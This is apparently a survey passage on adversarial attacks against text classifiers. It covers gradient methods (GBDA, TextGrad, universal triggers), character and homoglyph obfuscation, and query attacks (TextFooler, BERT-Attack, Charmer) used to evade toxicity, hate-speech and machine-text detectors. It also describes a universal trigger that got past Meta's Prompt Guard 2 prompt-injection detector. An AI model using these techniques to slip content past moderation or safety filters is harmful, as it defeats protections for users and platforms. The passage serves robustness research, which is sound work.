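An attacker needs white-box access to the model only to find a universal trigger, so one person with that access can supply triggers to many others who lack it. However, most triggers look like nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which builds on this method, attributes this to the search updating tokens separately. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) addresses the problem by skipping word pieces and special tokens during the search, while *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generates whole phrases that read more naturally.

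### Optimising a blend of tokens

Swapping a token changes the input in one large step. Continuous relaxation temporarily lets a position hold a mixture of tokens, so an attacker can take small steps, as PGD does on images. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) built their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) on this idea in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*.

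GBDA optimises a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax, which exponentiates the numbers in a row and divides by their sum, turns each row into probabilities. The model then receives the average of all the token embeddings at that position, weighted by these probabilities. Take the earlier embeddings of "good" (1, 1), "decent" (0.6, 1.8) and "awful" (−2, 0.5), with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixed embedding is

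0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 1.8) + 0.1 × (−2, 0.5) = (0.62, 1.11)

GBDA gives the network a weighted average of token embeddings at each position. No word has this averaged embedding, but the network can still process it, so GBDA can compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's weight is the dot product of that token's embedding and g, the same quantity that HotFlip compares. Unlike HotFlip, which swaps whole tokens, GBDA can shift the weights slightly and then compute a new gradient.

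A blend may fool the model even if none of the words in it would. GBDA reduces this problem by adding random noise to Θ, so that each blend leans towards a different token. The weight of token j at a given position is

πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + γⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + γᵥ)/T)

where the γ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and T is a temperature. With Gumbel noise, picking the token with the largest Θ + γ is the same as drawing a token at random with its softmax probability. The formula replaces that abrupt choice with a smooth one that has a gradient, and approaches the abrupt choice as T falls to zero.

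In the example, let Θ contain the logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the noise is 0.1, 1.9 and −0.3. At T = 1, the weights are 0.35 for "good", 0.61 for "decent" and 0.03 for "awful", so the mixed embedding is (0.65, 1.47). At T = 0.1, "decent" has a weight of 0.996, so the mixed embedding is almost exactly the embedding of "decent". Most other draws of the noise would give "good" the largest weight.

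GBDA adjusts Θ to minimise the average, over many such draws, of

margin loss + λ₁ · (negative log-likelihood) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

The margin loss is max(s_true − s_other + κ, 0), where s_true is the model's score for the correct class and s_other is its highest score for any wrong class. With κ = 5, the loss is 8 when the correct class leads by 3 and falls to zero once a wrong class leads by 5. After that, only the two penalties influence Θ.

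The first penalty uses a separate language model to measure how improbable the sequence of tokens is, which discourages ungrammatical text. This language model must use the same vocabulary as the target, so Guo and colleagues trained one for the attack on BERT. The second penalty uses BERTScore, which matches each original token with the token in the altered text that is most similar in context, and gives rare words more weight. Both penalties also work on blends, so the attacker can differentiate the whole expression.

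Guo and colleagues started the search close to the original text. They set the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all others to zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. Optimisation then moves some probability to other tokens.

GBDA produces actual text by drawing a token at each position from the final probabilities, then tests the result on the model. It stops at the first text that the model misclassifies, or after 100 attempts. These repeated draws make up for much of the inaccuracy of the blends. If only 5% of the texts drawn were adversarial, 100 independent draws would include at least one adversarial text 99.4% of the time.

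They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The results for BERT classifiers were as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |

A separate sentence-embedding model supplied the similarity scores, on which identical texts score 1.

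The AG News figures correspond to an attack success rate of about 97%, but the penalties only discourage changes and set no fixed limit on how many words the attack may replace. When *TextGrad* tested GBDA on AG News with a limit of 25% of the words, GBDA succeeded 70% of the time, although other differences in the set-up may account for part of the gap. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the attack turned an article about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union into one about talks with "Barcelona", and the classifier's label changed from World to Business.

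Without the fluency penalty, the same article contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations", because adjacent word pieces did not form words.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It is also wasteful, because a text of 50 tokens requires a table of 1.5 million numbers even if only a few words change. Each step requires forward and backward passes through the target model, the language model and the similarity model, though one model can serve as both of the last two. Guo and colleagues reported an average of 20 seconds per adversarial example. They also used the optimised tables for transfer attacks on other models.

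### Separating where from what

TextGrad makes the problem smaller by giving each position a short list of candidate tokens from a masked language model, which has learned to predict missing words from their context. One forward pass on the original text provides the candidates for every position. A candidate can fit the context but still change the text's meaning.

The attack then optimises two sets of probabilities. For each position i, zᵢ is the probability of editing it, and uᵢⱼ is the probability of using candidate j if it does. The sum of the zᵢ may not exceed the budget k, and the uᵢⱼ at each position must add up to 1. Each iteration has four steps:

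1. Draw several texts at random, 20 in the experiments, using z to choose the positions and u to choose the replacements.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to z and u on each text, and average over the texts.
3. Move z and u a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project them back to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.

Suppose the budget is one edit and a step has moved the probabilities for three positions to 0.9, 0.7 and −0.1. The nearest permitted values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The first two positions both keep a probability above zero, so a later step can still favour the second if its replacement works better. An attack that starts by ranking positions would already have chosen one.

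Unlike GBDA, which uses blends, TextGrad measures its gradients on actual texts. If the formula for the altered input is applied to embeddings, the derivative with respect to zᵢ is the swap estimate for the replacement drawn at position i. Some of the 20 texts contain the edit and others don't, so the average can include slopes measured at both the original word and its replacement. HotFlip uses only the slope at the original word.

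TextGrad's loss also includes a fluency penalty, which is the increase in the masked model's loss caused by the chosen replacements. The attack part of the loss is a margin loss with κ = 0, so it drops to zero as soon as the label changes. From then on, the optimisation improves fluency unless the label changes back.

On film-review sentences from the two-class version of SST, the attack's success rate against BERT rose with the share of words it could change. The rate was 31.6% when the attack could change 5% of the words (about one in a 20-word sentence), 56.8% at 10%, 88.7% at 20% and 95.8% at 30%. In the same experiments, TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text and GBDA took 11.4.

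### Character edits through word pieces

GBDA and TextGrad usually replace words or parts of words without trying to make the result look like a typing error. Liu and colleagues found a way to make character edits with token gradients, after observing that replacing a token inside a word can have the same result as changing its characters. If "dallas" is split into the tokens "da", "ll" and "as", replacing "ll" with "11" produces "da11as". A longer replacement can insert characters, and a shorter one can delete them.

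Their attack first ranks the words by the length of the gradient at their embeddings, averaged over the pieces of each word. It then splits the chosen words into smaller pieces, since the ordinary tokeniser keeps most correctly spelt words whole or nearly whole. To split a word, it takes the longest available piece from the first half and the longest from the second half, and tokenises whatever is left between them. It optimises only these middle pieces, using the same Gumbel-softmax blends as GBDA.

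Liu and colleagues applied the loss both to the blend and to the single most probable token in it, because the blend can fool the classifier even when that token does not. To make the edits less noticeable, they also penalised differences in length and appearance between the old and new tokens. To compare appearance, they drew every token in the vocabulary in Helvetica and ran the pictures through an image network to get visual embeddings. This penalty favours replacements that look like the original, such as "econ0my" for "economy".

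On AG News, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with an average of 17.3 character edits per text. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 2.4%, but raised the average to 37.8 edits. Choosing words at random instead of by gradient reduced accuracy only to 54.2%, so most of the attack's effect on this dataset came from the choice of which words to misspell.

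The edits lowered people's classification accuracy on AG News from 90.3% to 80.8% in a test that used 100 selected sentences from each dataset.

The attack chooses its own split of each word, but the finished text has to pass through the ordinary tokeniser, which may split it differently. For instance, "bo", "sl" and "on" come back as "bos" and "lon". Liu and colleagues reported that this happened to 31.2% of the altered words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail. GBDA has the same problem on a smaller scale. Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed, and they measured accuracy after tokenising the text again.

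The method also cannot produce a misspelling that requires a middle piece missing from BERT's vocabulary, even if that misspelling would be the most damaging one. It recovers many character edits but cannot search all of them, whereas HotFlip can on a character model.

### What each method needs from the model

White-box access normally means having the whole model, but attacks differ in which parts of it they use. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, collected 17 optimisers for text attacks in one open-source program and listed the access each one requires. The optimisers relevant to classifiers fall into these groups:

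| Method | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| HotFlip and the search for universal triggers | Submit token sequences and obtain gradients |
| GBDA | Submit embeddings and obtain gradients |
| Search guided by another model's gradients | Submit token sequences |
| Random search | Submit text |

TROPT's loss for classifiers requires a score for each class, so even random search with this loss needs more than the predicted label. When an attacker submits text instead of tokens, the tokeniser may split it differently from what the attacker intended. Several of the optimisers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments therefore discarded any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and back.

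Researchers also use the swap estimate to optimise prompts for generative language models, and much of the recent work on these searches comes from that field. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers, but not on classifiers. The closest comparison used models that produce embeddings for search engines. Its three leading optimisers all used gradients to shortlist tokens and then tested the shortlist on the model, as Wallace and colleagues had done in 2019. The approach is therefore likely to still be strong for classifiers, though this comparison does not establish that.

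Ben-Tov and Sharif tried one of the leading optimisers on a transformer classifier, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to divert a language model from its task). They optimised a single universal trigger on 50 messages containing such injections. When they appended it to messages not used in the search, the detector labelled the vast majority as benign. They presented this as a small proof of concept, and it covers only one detector with 86 million parameters. Still, it shows that a universal trigger can work on a recent transformer built to protect other models from manipulation.

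## Obfuscation that consults no model

Model-independent obfuscation doesn't use a model at any stage, unlike a universal trigger, which takes a model to find. White-box and query-based attacks compute the altered text from both the original text x and the classifier f. An obfuscating rule computes it from x alone, perhaps with some random choices, so replacing f with a different classifier would not change the result.

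The rule for altering text may be a program or a human habit. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings that people have written, contrasts these with edits that researchers devised from known weaknesses of text models. Both kinds can be made without consulting a model, even if the researchers know how classifiers work in general. But an attacker who tries several edits on the target classifier and keeps the most effective one has consulted a model, however simple the edits are. Several well-known studies of simple edits include a step like this, so their success rates are probably higher than an attacker without feedback could expect.

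Edits made without consulting a model can change how a classifier splits text into words, how it recognises each word, which character codes it receives, or how much evidence the text contains for each class. They can also replace the wording altogether.

### Spaces and punctuation inside words

A person reading "The mus eum opens on Tuesday" still recognizes "museum", but a word-level classifier that splits text at spaces gets two unknown words, "mus" and "eum". A model that splits words into pieces gets fragments whose embeddings it learned from other words. A character-level model is the least affected, since it loses only the letter sequences that run across the gap.

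Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tried such edits on Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. They altered the offensive words in nine sample phrases from its website by inserting dots or spaces, doubling a letter, or swapping two letters. The phrases scored between 79% and 91% before the edits and between 2% and 20% after. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when "stupid" became "stuipd".

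Hosseini and colleagues assumed an attacker who keeps trying edits until the score drops, so their results on the nine phrases don't show how well a fixed rule would work. Random misspellings of the offensive words worked less well, but an edit that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to lower the score of others containing the same word. An attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of altered words once and reuse it without further queries.

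In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues repeated the nine edits and found that most no longer worked well. The altered phrases scored 0.72 on average, up from 0.14 in 2017, so Perspective had evidently been updated. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not significantly improved since the 2017 attack. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2026 paper is about negation, and a service can improve on misspellings without improving on negation. Hosseini and colleagues had also found that "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 0.83.

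Gröndahl and colleagues also tested fixed rules against seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. Two used short sequences of characters as features, and five used words. The table gives F1 scores for the hate-speech class. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hate speech with the share of hate speech that the classifier finds, and is 0 if the classifier finds none. "Network" stands for a combined convolutional and recurrent network, and A, B and C are three sets of tweets.

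| Classifier and data | Unaltered | Typing errors | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, simple neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, network, A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
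| Words, network, B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Words, network, C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Words, LSTM, B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression, A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The rules altered only the hate speech, so the number of false alarms stayed the same and the lower scores came entirely from hate speech that the classifiers missed. Removing every space turned a whole tweet into a single unknown word, and the word-level classifiers then detected almost no hate speech. The character-level classifiers lost only the character sequences that included a space.

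A classifier can treat an unknown word as evidence for one class. The network trained on set C seemed unusually good at recognising tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and correctly labelled 89% of them as non-hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues found that more than 40% of the words in these tweets were unknown to the network, and that it had learned to associate unknown words with the non-hateful class. Misspelling a hateful word therefore removes evidence of hate speech and also adds evidence against it. A classifier with the opposite association would treat the misspelling as evidence of hate speech, and an attacker who consults no model can't tell which association the classifier has learned.

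### Typing errors

Transposing two letters turns "museum" into "musuem". A word-level model again gets an unknown word, while a character-level model gets a string that shares some sequences with the original. Gröndahl and colleagues swapped two letters near the middle of each word of four or more letters, because psychologists have found that readers depend more on the first and last letters. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests detectors of machine-written text, imitates human typing more closely by choosing errors according to the measured frequencies of real ones.

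Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much different typing errors degrade machine translation. They altered the source text by four artificial rules and collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays. Their results for three German-to-English systems are given in BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

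| System | Clean text | Two letters swapped per word | One wrong key per word | All letters scrambled | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Real mistakes seem to be the mildest, but the comparison is uneven because Belinkov and Bisk had collected mistakes for only about 40% of the words in the German test text, while the artificial rules altered nearly every word long enough to qualify.

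They also built a system that represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings. Scrambling the letters doesn't change the average, so this system scored 34.26 on scrambled French. It scored only 4.27 when each word contained one mistyped letter. A mistyped letter changes which letters the word contains, so a model that withstands scrambling can still fail on typos.

These figures can't be used as error rates for classifiers. A translation system has to translate every word, whereas a classifier may still reach the right label from the few words that remain intact.

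### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store each character as a number, and the Cyrillic letter "е" has a different number from the Latin "e" even though the two look alike in most fonts. If a writer uses the Cyrillic letter in "museum", readers notice nothing, but the classifier in effect receives a misspelling.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested VIPER, a program that gives each character in a text a probability p of being replaced with one that looks similar. An "easy" version only adds an accent to a letter. A harder version chooses among up to 20 variants of the same letter, some of which look rather different from the original.

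Six people tried to restore the original sentences. They restored 75% of the easy ones exactly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, where the errors were ordinary copying mistakes. Even with 80% of characters open to substitution, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. The language-processing programs did much worse, and the easy version reduced their performance about as much as the harder one. This makes sense for programs with no information about what characters look like, because they can't detect that an "e" with a small accent is closer to a plain "e" than a much stranger variant is.

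Three programs that label words by part of speech fell below 60% of their normal score when each letter had a probability of p = 0.4 of being altered, which changes at least one letter in 92% of five-letter words. Classifiers of toxic comments lost 30% of their score only at p = 0.9. Eger and colleagues scored these classifiers by the probability of ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing. If the normal score was close to 100%, a 30% loss is therefore about three fifths of the drop to random guessing.

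At p = 0.1, VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. In 55% of these cases, it had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words. Altering the decisive words in one comment reduced its total score across six kinds of toxicity from 3.29 to 0.11. In another comment, VIPER altered only the word "he", and the score rose from 3.26 to 3.39.

Some edits leave no visible trace at all. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied look-alike characters together with three other kinds of edit:

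- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but can split a word in two for the tokeniser.
- Reordering characters tell the screen to display letters in a different order from the stored one, so a text stored as "muesum" can appear as "museum".
- Deletion characters hide a letter from the reader without removing it from the stored text. "muxseum" with a backspace after the "x" appears as "museum", but the classifier still receives the "x".

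Boucher and colleagues report that arbitrarily inserting such characters usually makes models less accurate, but their main measurements come from a query-based attack. For each text, they started with 32 candidate edits and improved them over up to ten rounds, running the model on each new candidate and keeping those that changed its output most. On 250 toxic sentences, up to five edits chosen this way lowered the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by as much as 75%. A fixed rule that makes the same kinds of edit would probably do less damage.

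Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on two other models that recognised names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues thought IBM's classifier was probably unaffected because its tokeniser discards these characters. An attacker without feedback from such a system would not learn that every edit had failed.

According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company discovered in 2018 that senders of fraudulent emails were placing invisible characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters. Look-alike characters may still work on recent language models. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) claims that they can fool all modern ones, but it tested them on homework problems from one course, not on classification.

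### Detectors of machine-written text

Two studies, six years apart, used look-alike characters against classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human text, and their results differ widely. Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, used 5,000 texts generated by the language model GPT-2. Their detector, based on the transformer RoBERTa, recognised 97.44% of the unaltered texts. To compare letters, they first replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text. Replacing "a" and "e" worked best, reducing detection to 13.57%, while replacing "p" reduced it only to 42.25%. When they replaced every "a" and "e", the detector recognised 0.26% of the texts.

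Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, followed a similar method with a RoBERTa detector trained on M4, a more varied collection of human and machine-written texts:

| Characters replaced | Texts still detected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 15% | 60% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 59% |

Wolff and Wolff's strongest attack replaced "a" and "e", which make up about a fifth of the letters in English, so it altered roughly as much text as the 20% row. The detector they attacked missed nearly everything, while the newer one still caught 59%. They had an advantage because they chose the letters by testing them on the detector, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even replacing "p", which changed only 1.5% of characters, worked better for them than 20% substitution did in 2026.

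The detectors' treatment of unfamiliar text probably explains more. Wolff and Wolff recorded each word's position in a smaller GPT-2 model's ranked list of predictions. The average position was 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine-written text with look-alike characters. The altered texts were even less predictable than human writing, yet the detector classified them as human. Wolff and Wolff concluded that the detector had learned to recognise machine-written text and treated everything else as human.

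Creanga and Dinu's detector has the opposite bias. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of unaltered human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written, while its detection rate for heavily altered machine texts levelled off at 59%. That plateau may show only how often the detector labels strange text as machine-written, not that it still detects traces of the original. The exact figure is also uncertain, since 41% of the altered texts evaded the detector in this test but only 30% did in another part of the paper that used the same threshold.

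Wolff and Wolff also replaced 5% of the words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list of common ones. The replacements did not depend on the detector, yet they reduced the share of texts detected from 97.44% to 22.68%. They also worked against a second detector, GROVER. Its output was "quite sure" of machine authorship for 19 of 20 unaltered texts, but for only 8 after the misspellings and 3 when look-alikes were used instead.

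### Added words

Adding words to a text can change the label a classifier assigns, even if the original words stay intact. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score for the topic "culture" and assigns the topic if the average is above 0.5. In "The museum opens on Tuesday", "museum" scores 4 and the other four words score 0, so the average is 0.8. Adding fifteen words that score 0 lowers the average to 0.2, and the label changes even though none of the new words counts against "culture". If the classifier added up the scores instead of averaging them, neutral words would have no effect, and the attacker would need words that point to another topic, like the "good" words that Lowd and Meek added to spam.

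Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 random words, taken from the 1,000 most common in a collection of English books after removing words such as "the". Of the rules in the table, this one did the most damage to the character-level classifiers, which the other rules had affected less. Words typical of the non-hateful training texts did more damage, mostly by a small margin, but choosing them requires knowing or guessing what those texts contain.

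Common words hardly affected the logistic regression classifier trained on set A. It had three classes (hateful, offensive and neither), and most of its non-hateful training texts were offensive. Common words were therefore poor evidence for the offensive class, which was the one hateful tweets were most likely to be confused with.

For their final attack, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces and added the word "love", which they chose by intuition. Without spaces, the text becomes one unknown word that gives a word-level classifier no evidence of hate speech, and "love" then decides the classification if the unknown word leaves it in doubt. The F1 scores of the five word-level classifiers dropped to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-level classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

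The same edit brought all nine of Hosseini and colleagues' phrases below 0.40, the score under which Perspective classed a comment as unlikely to be toxic. Eight of the nine scored between 0.35 and 0.37, although the original phrases differed greatly in length and content. Such similar scores suggest that the edit left Perspective with almost no information about the phrases.

### Paraphrase and disguised authorship

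Changing "The museum opens on Tuesday" to "The gallery opens on Tuesday" produces no unknown tokens or broken words. The edit works only if the classifier has learned to treat "gallery" differently from "museum". An attacker with the gradient can estimate whether it has, but one who consults no model has to guess.

Creanga and Dinu had another language model, Mistral-7B, rewrite machine-written texts three times to make them sound more human. Their detector still caught 95% of them. Translating texts into French, then German, then back into English helped only 2% of them evade detection. Creanga and Dinu suggest that the detector responds to varied vocabulary, and that the rewriting increased this variety. The number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57.

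The rewriting lowered the average detection score from 0.9999 to 0.949, which means it made the texts slightly harder to detect, not easier as they write. They show this for only one detector, and they note that in earlier studies paraphrasing had reduced other detectors almost to guessing.

People also use fixed rules to rewrite text and hide who wrote it. Programs that identify authors rely on habits such as sentence length, punctuation, contractions and how often the writer uses small words like "of" and "but". A writer can disguise these habits by expanding every contraction, splitting long sentences, replacing favourite words with common synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. None of these rules requires access to the program that will examine the text, although later methods use an authorship classifier to choose the changes.

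Such rewriting doesn't always produce an adversarial example, because the altered text may mislead human readers too. Hosseini and colleagues made this point about an earlier method for hiding a writer's gender. Likewise, a well-disguised text may fool both the program and a reader who knows the author's style.

*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) hides an author's style by replacing characters with look-alikes, which leaves the wording unchanged. It notes that programs based on short character sequences tolerate noisy text, so misspellings may hide an author from them less well than from programs based on whole words. Similarly, in Gröndahl and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, typing errors lowered the scores of most word-level classifiers much more than those of character-level ones.

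### Working without feedback

An attacker who alters text by a fixed rule needs no copy of the model, no training data and no account with the service. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that operators could block users who repeatedly try to get past a filter, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who submits only the finished text. One rule can also work on many systems because they have similar weaknesses. Removing spaces and adding "love" defeated five word-level classifiers that differed in design and training data.

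The main disadvantage is that the attacker doesn't know which edits matter. Suppose the attacker has to alter two particular words to change a label. If a rule alters each word independently with probability q, it alters both with probability q², which is once in 400 attempts at q = 0.05. To succeed 90% of the time, the rule has to alter about 95% of the words, while an attacker who knew the two words would alter only those. Random rules therefore often cause a lot of visible damage. Invisible and look-alike characters avoid this, but Creanga and Dinu note that software can easily detect look-alikes by checking the character codes.

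Human judgement can make up for some of the missing information. The person who writes "vi@gra" has never seen the filter's weights but can guess which word triggers it. Eger and colleagues' list of 20 offensive words came from the same kind of guess. Guessing is much harder when a classifier relies on patterns spread across the whole text, as detectors of machine-written text seem to do, because no particular word is the obvious one to change.

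## Attacks that use a model's outputs or another model's gradients

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores can measure how much a word contributes by removing it and checking how the scores change. An attacker who sees little or nothing of the target can take the same measurements or compute gradients on a substitute model, in the hope that the target has the same weaknesses.

### Ranking words by removing them

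Most query-based attacks on words have two stages. First, the attacker removes or masks each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct class falls. Then the attacker tries replacements, starting with the word whose removal or masking lowered that score the most.

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly gives "The plot drags badly" a probability of 0.90 of being negative. In this invented example, removing one word at a time has these effects:

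| Word removed | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| plot | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| drags | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| badly | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The attacker starts with "drags" and tries three substitutes. "Crawls" lowers the probability to 0.74, "trails" to 0.66 and "lags" to 0.58, so the attacker keeps "lags" and moves on to "badly". "Poorly" lowers the probability to 0.55 and "severely" to 0.44, so the classifier now labels "The plot lags severely" as positive, though a reader still takes it as a complaint. The attack took ten queries: one for the original text, four for the removals and five for the substitutes.

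The drop exactly measures the effect of removing the word, but the attacker will replace it instead. Removal is also a poor measure of the importance of words that duplicate each other. In "awful plot, terrible acting", removing either adjective leaves the other to support the negative label, so both may get a low score even though the label depends on them.

### DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

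*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score and then misspells the top ones. It swaps two letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one at random. A word-level model maps nearly every misspelling to the same "unknown" word, so the choice of typo hardly matters. DeepWordBug therefore doesn't test its typos on the target, and needs only one or two queries per word. It misspells words in order of rank until it has used up its edit budget.

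Gao and colleagues compared four ways to rank words. For "drags" in the example, they are:

- Replace-1: the score of the whole text minus its score with "drags" replaced by an unknown word.
- Temporal head: the score of "The plot drags" minus the score of "The plot".
- Temporal tail: the score of "drags badly" minus the score of "badly".
- Combined: the head score plus a multiple of the tail score.

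The head and tail scores suit recurrent networks, which read text word by word. On eight datasets, with up to 30 character edits per text, the tail score reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% relative to its original value, slightly more than Replace-1 at 63%. Against a character-level convolutional network, Replace-1 reduced accuracy by 49% and the head score by only 11%, the same as editing characters at random. Choosing a good ranking therefore depends on knowing or guessing the target's network type, and Replace-1 is the safest choice without that knowledge.

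The limit of 30 edits was high for short texts. AG News texts averaged 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell about three quarters of the words in a typical one. The random baseline, which misspelled 30 words chosen at random, should therefore have garbled most of each text, yet the LSTM's accuracy only fell from 90.5% to 89.3%. Perhaps many of the random edits fell on the padding added to short inputs.

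TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. It ranks words by deletion. If deleting a word changes the label, the word's score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. For each word in order, excluding stop words, the attack then does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original, using embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
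2. It discards those with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate sentence encoder.
3. It submits the remaining versions to the target. If any of them changes the label, it chooses the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest score for the correct class and goes on to the next word.

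Unlike DeepWordBug, TextFooler uses most of its queries to test replacements. Against BERT, it used an average of 357 queries on AG News texts of 43 words and 1,134 on IMDB reviews of 215 words.

To measure what the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the same way but chose the words at random. The attack then reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% with the ranking. On short film reviews, accuracy was 68.3% with random words and 11.5% with the ranking. Most of TextFooler's strength therefore comes from replacing the right words, as Gao and colleagues also found for misspellings.

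TextFooler did worst on a dataset of real and fake news articles. It easily made BERT label real articles as fake, but making it label fake articles as real was much harder. BERT still classified 19.3% of the articles correctly after the attack, which used an average of 4,403 queries per article.

Synonyms taken from a list may not fit the sentence. "Testifies" can be a near-synonym of "shows", but not in "one man shows the ransom money to the other". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses BERT to propose the replacements. BERT is first trained as a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence. The attack can use this original BERT against classifiers built from it.

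In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, BERT-Attack needed fewer queries per text than TextFooler, with 213 versus 357 on AG News and 454 versus 1,134 on IMDB. It also left the target model slightly less accurate on both datasets. They point out a drawback with rare words, which BERT splits into pieces. BERT-Attack proposes candidates for each piece and scores every combination, so a word of four pieces with ten candidates each would have 10,000 possible replacements.

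### Charmer's search through characters and gaps

Ranking whole words is a coarse way to choose character edits, because it doesn't show which letter to change or whether adding one would do more damage. Trying every edit would, as Pruthi and colleagues did with their restricted set of typos, but this takes many queries for a long text. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, shortened this search by ranking individual positions. Their attack, Charmer, works as follows:

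1. List every position in the text, counting each character and each gap between characters, including the gaps at the start and end. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions, so "Hello" has 11.
2. Put a space in each position in turn and query the model. In a gap, this inserts a space. On a character, it replaces that character, and if the character is already a space, Charmer deletes it.
3. Keep the n positions where this test raised the loss most. The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the label changes when it reaches zero.
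4. At each of these n positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion, and keep the single edit that gives the highest loss.
5. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the edited text.

Treating gaps as positions makes insertions, deletions and substitutions all replacements. An insertion replaces an empty gap with a letter, and a deletion replaces a letter with nothing. Each counts as one edit, whereas HotFlip has to estimate an insertion as a series of swaps.

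For a 200-character text, a 70-character alphabet and n = 20, step 2 takes 401 queries and step 4 takes 20 × 71 = 1,420, or about 1,800 in total per edit. Trying every character at every position would take 401 × 71, or about 28,000 queries. On AG News, Charmer took 8.7 seconds per text against BERT, and the method of Pruthi and colleagues took 49.5 seconds.

DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank the words once, at the start. Charmer ranks the positions again after every edit, so it can account for cases where one misspelling makes a second in the same word pointless. But the test in step 2 uses only one character, a space. Splitting a word with a space may have little effect at a position where a particular letter would have a large one, and Charmer would then never try that letter. Like any greedy search, it can also miss pairs of edits that work only together.

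Charmer needs the model's scores and many more queries than the word attacks do. Four edits to the 200-character text would take more than 7,000 queries, compared with TextFooler's average of 357 on AG News.

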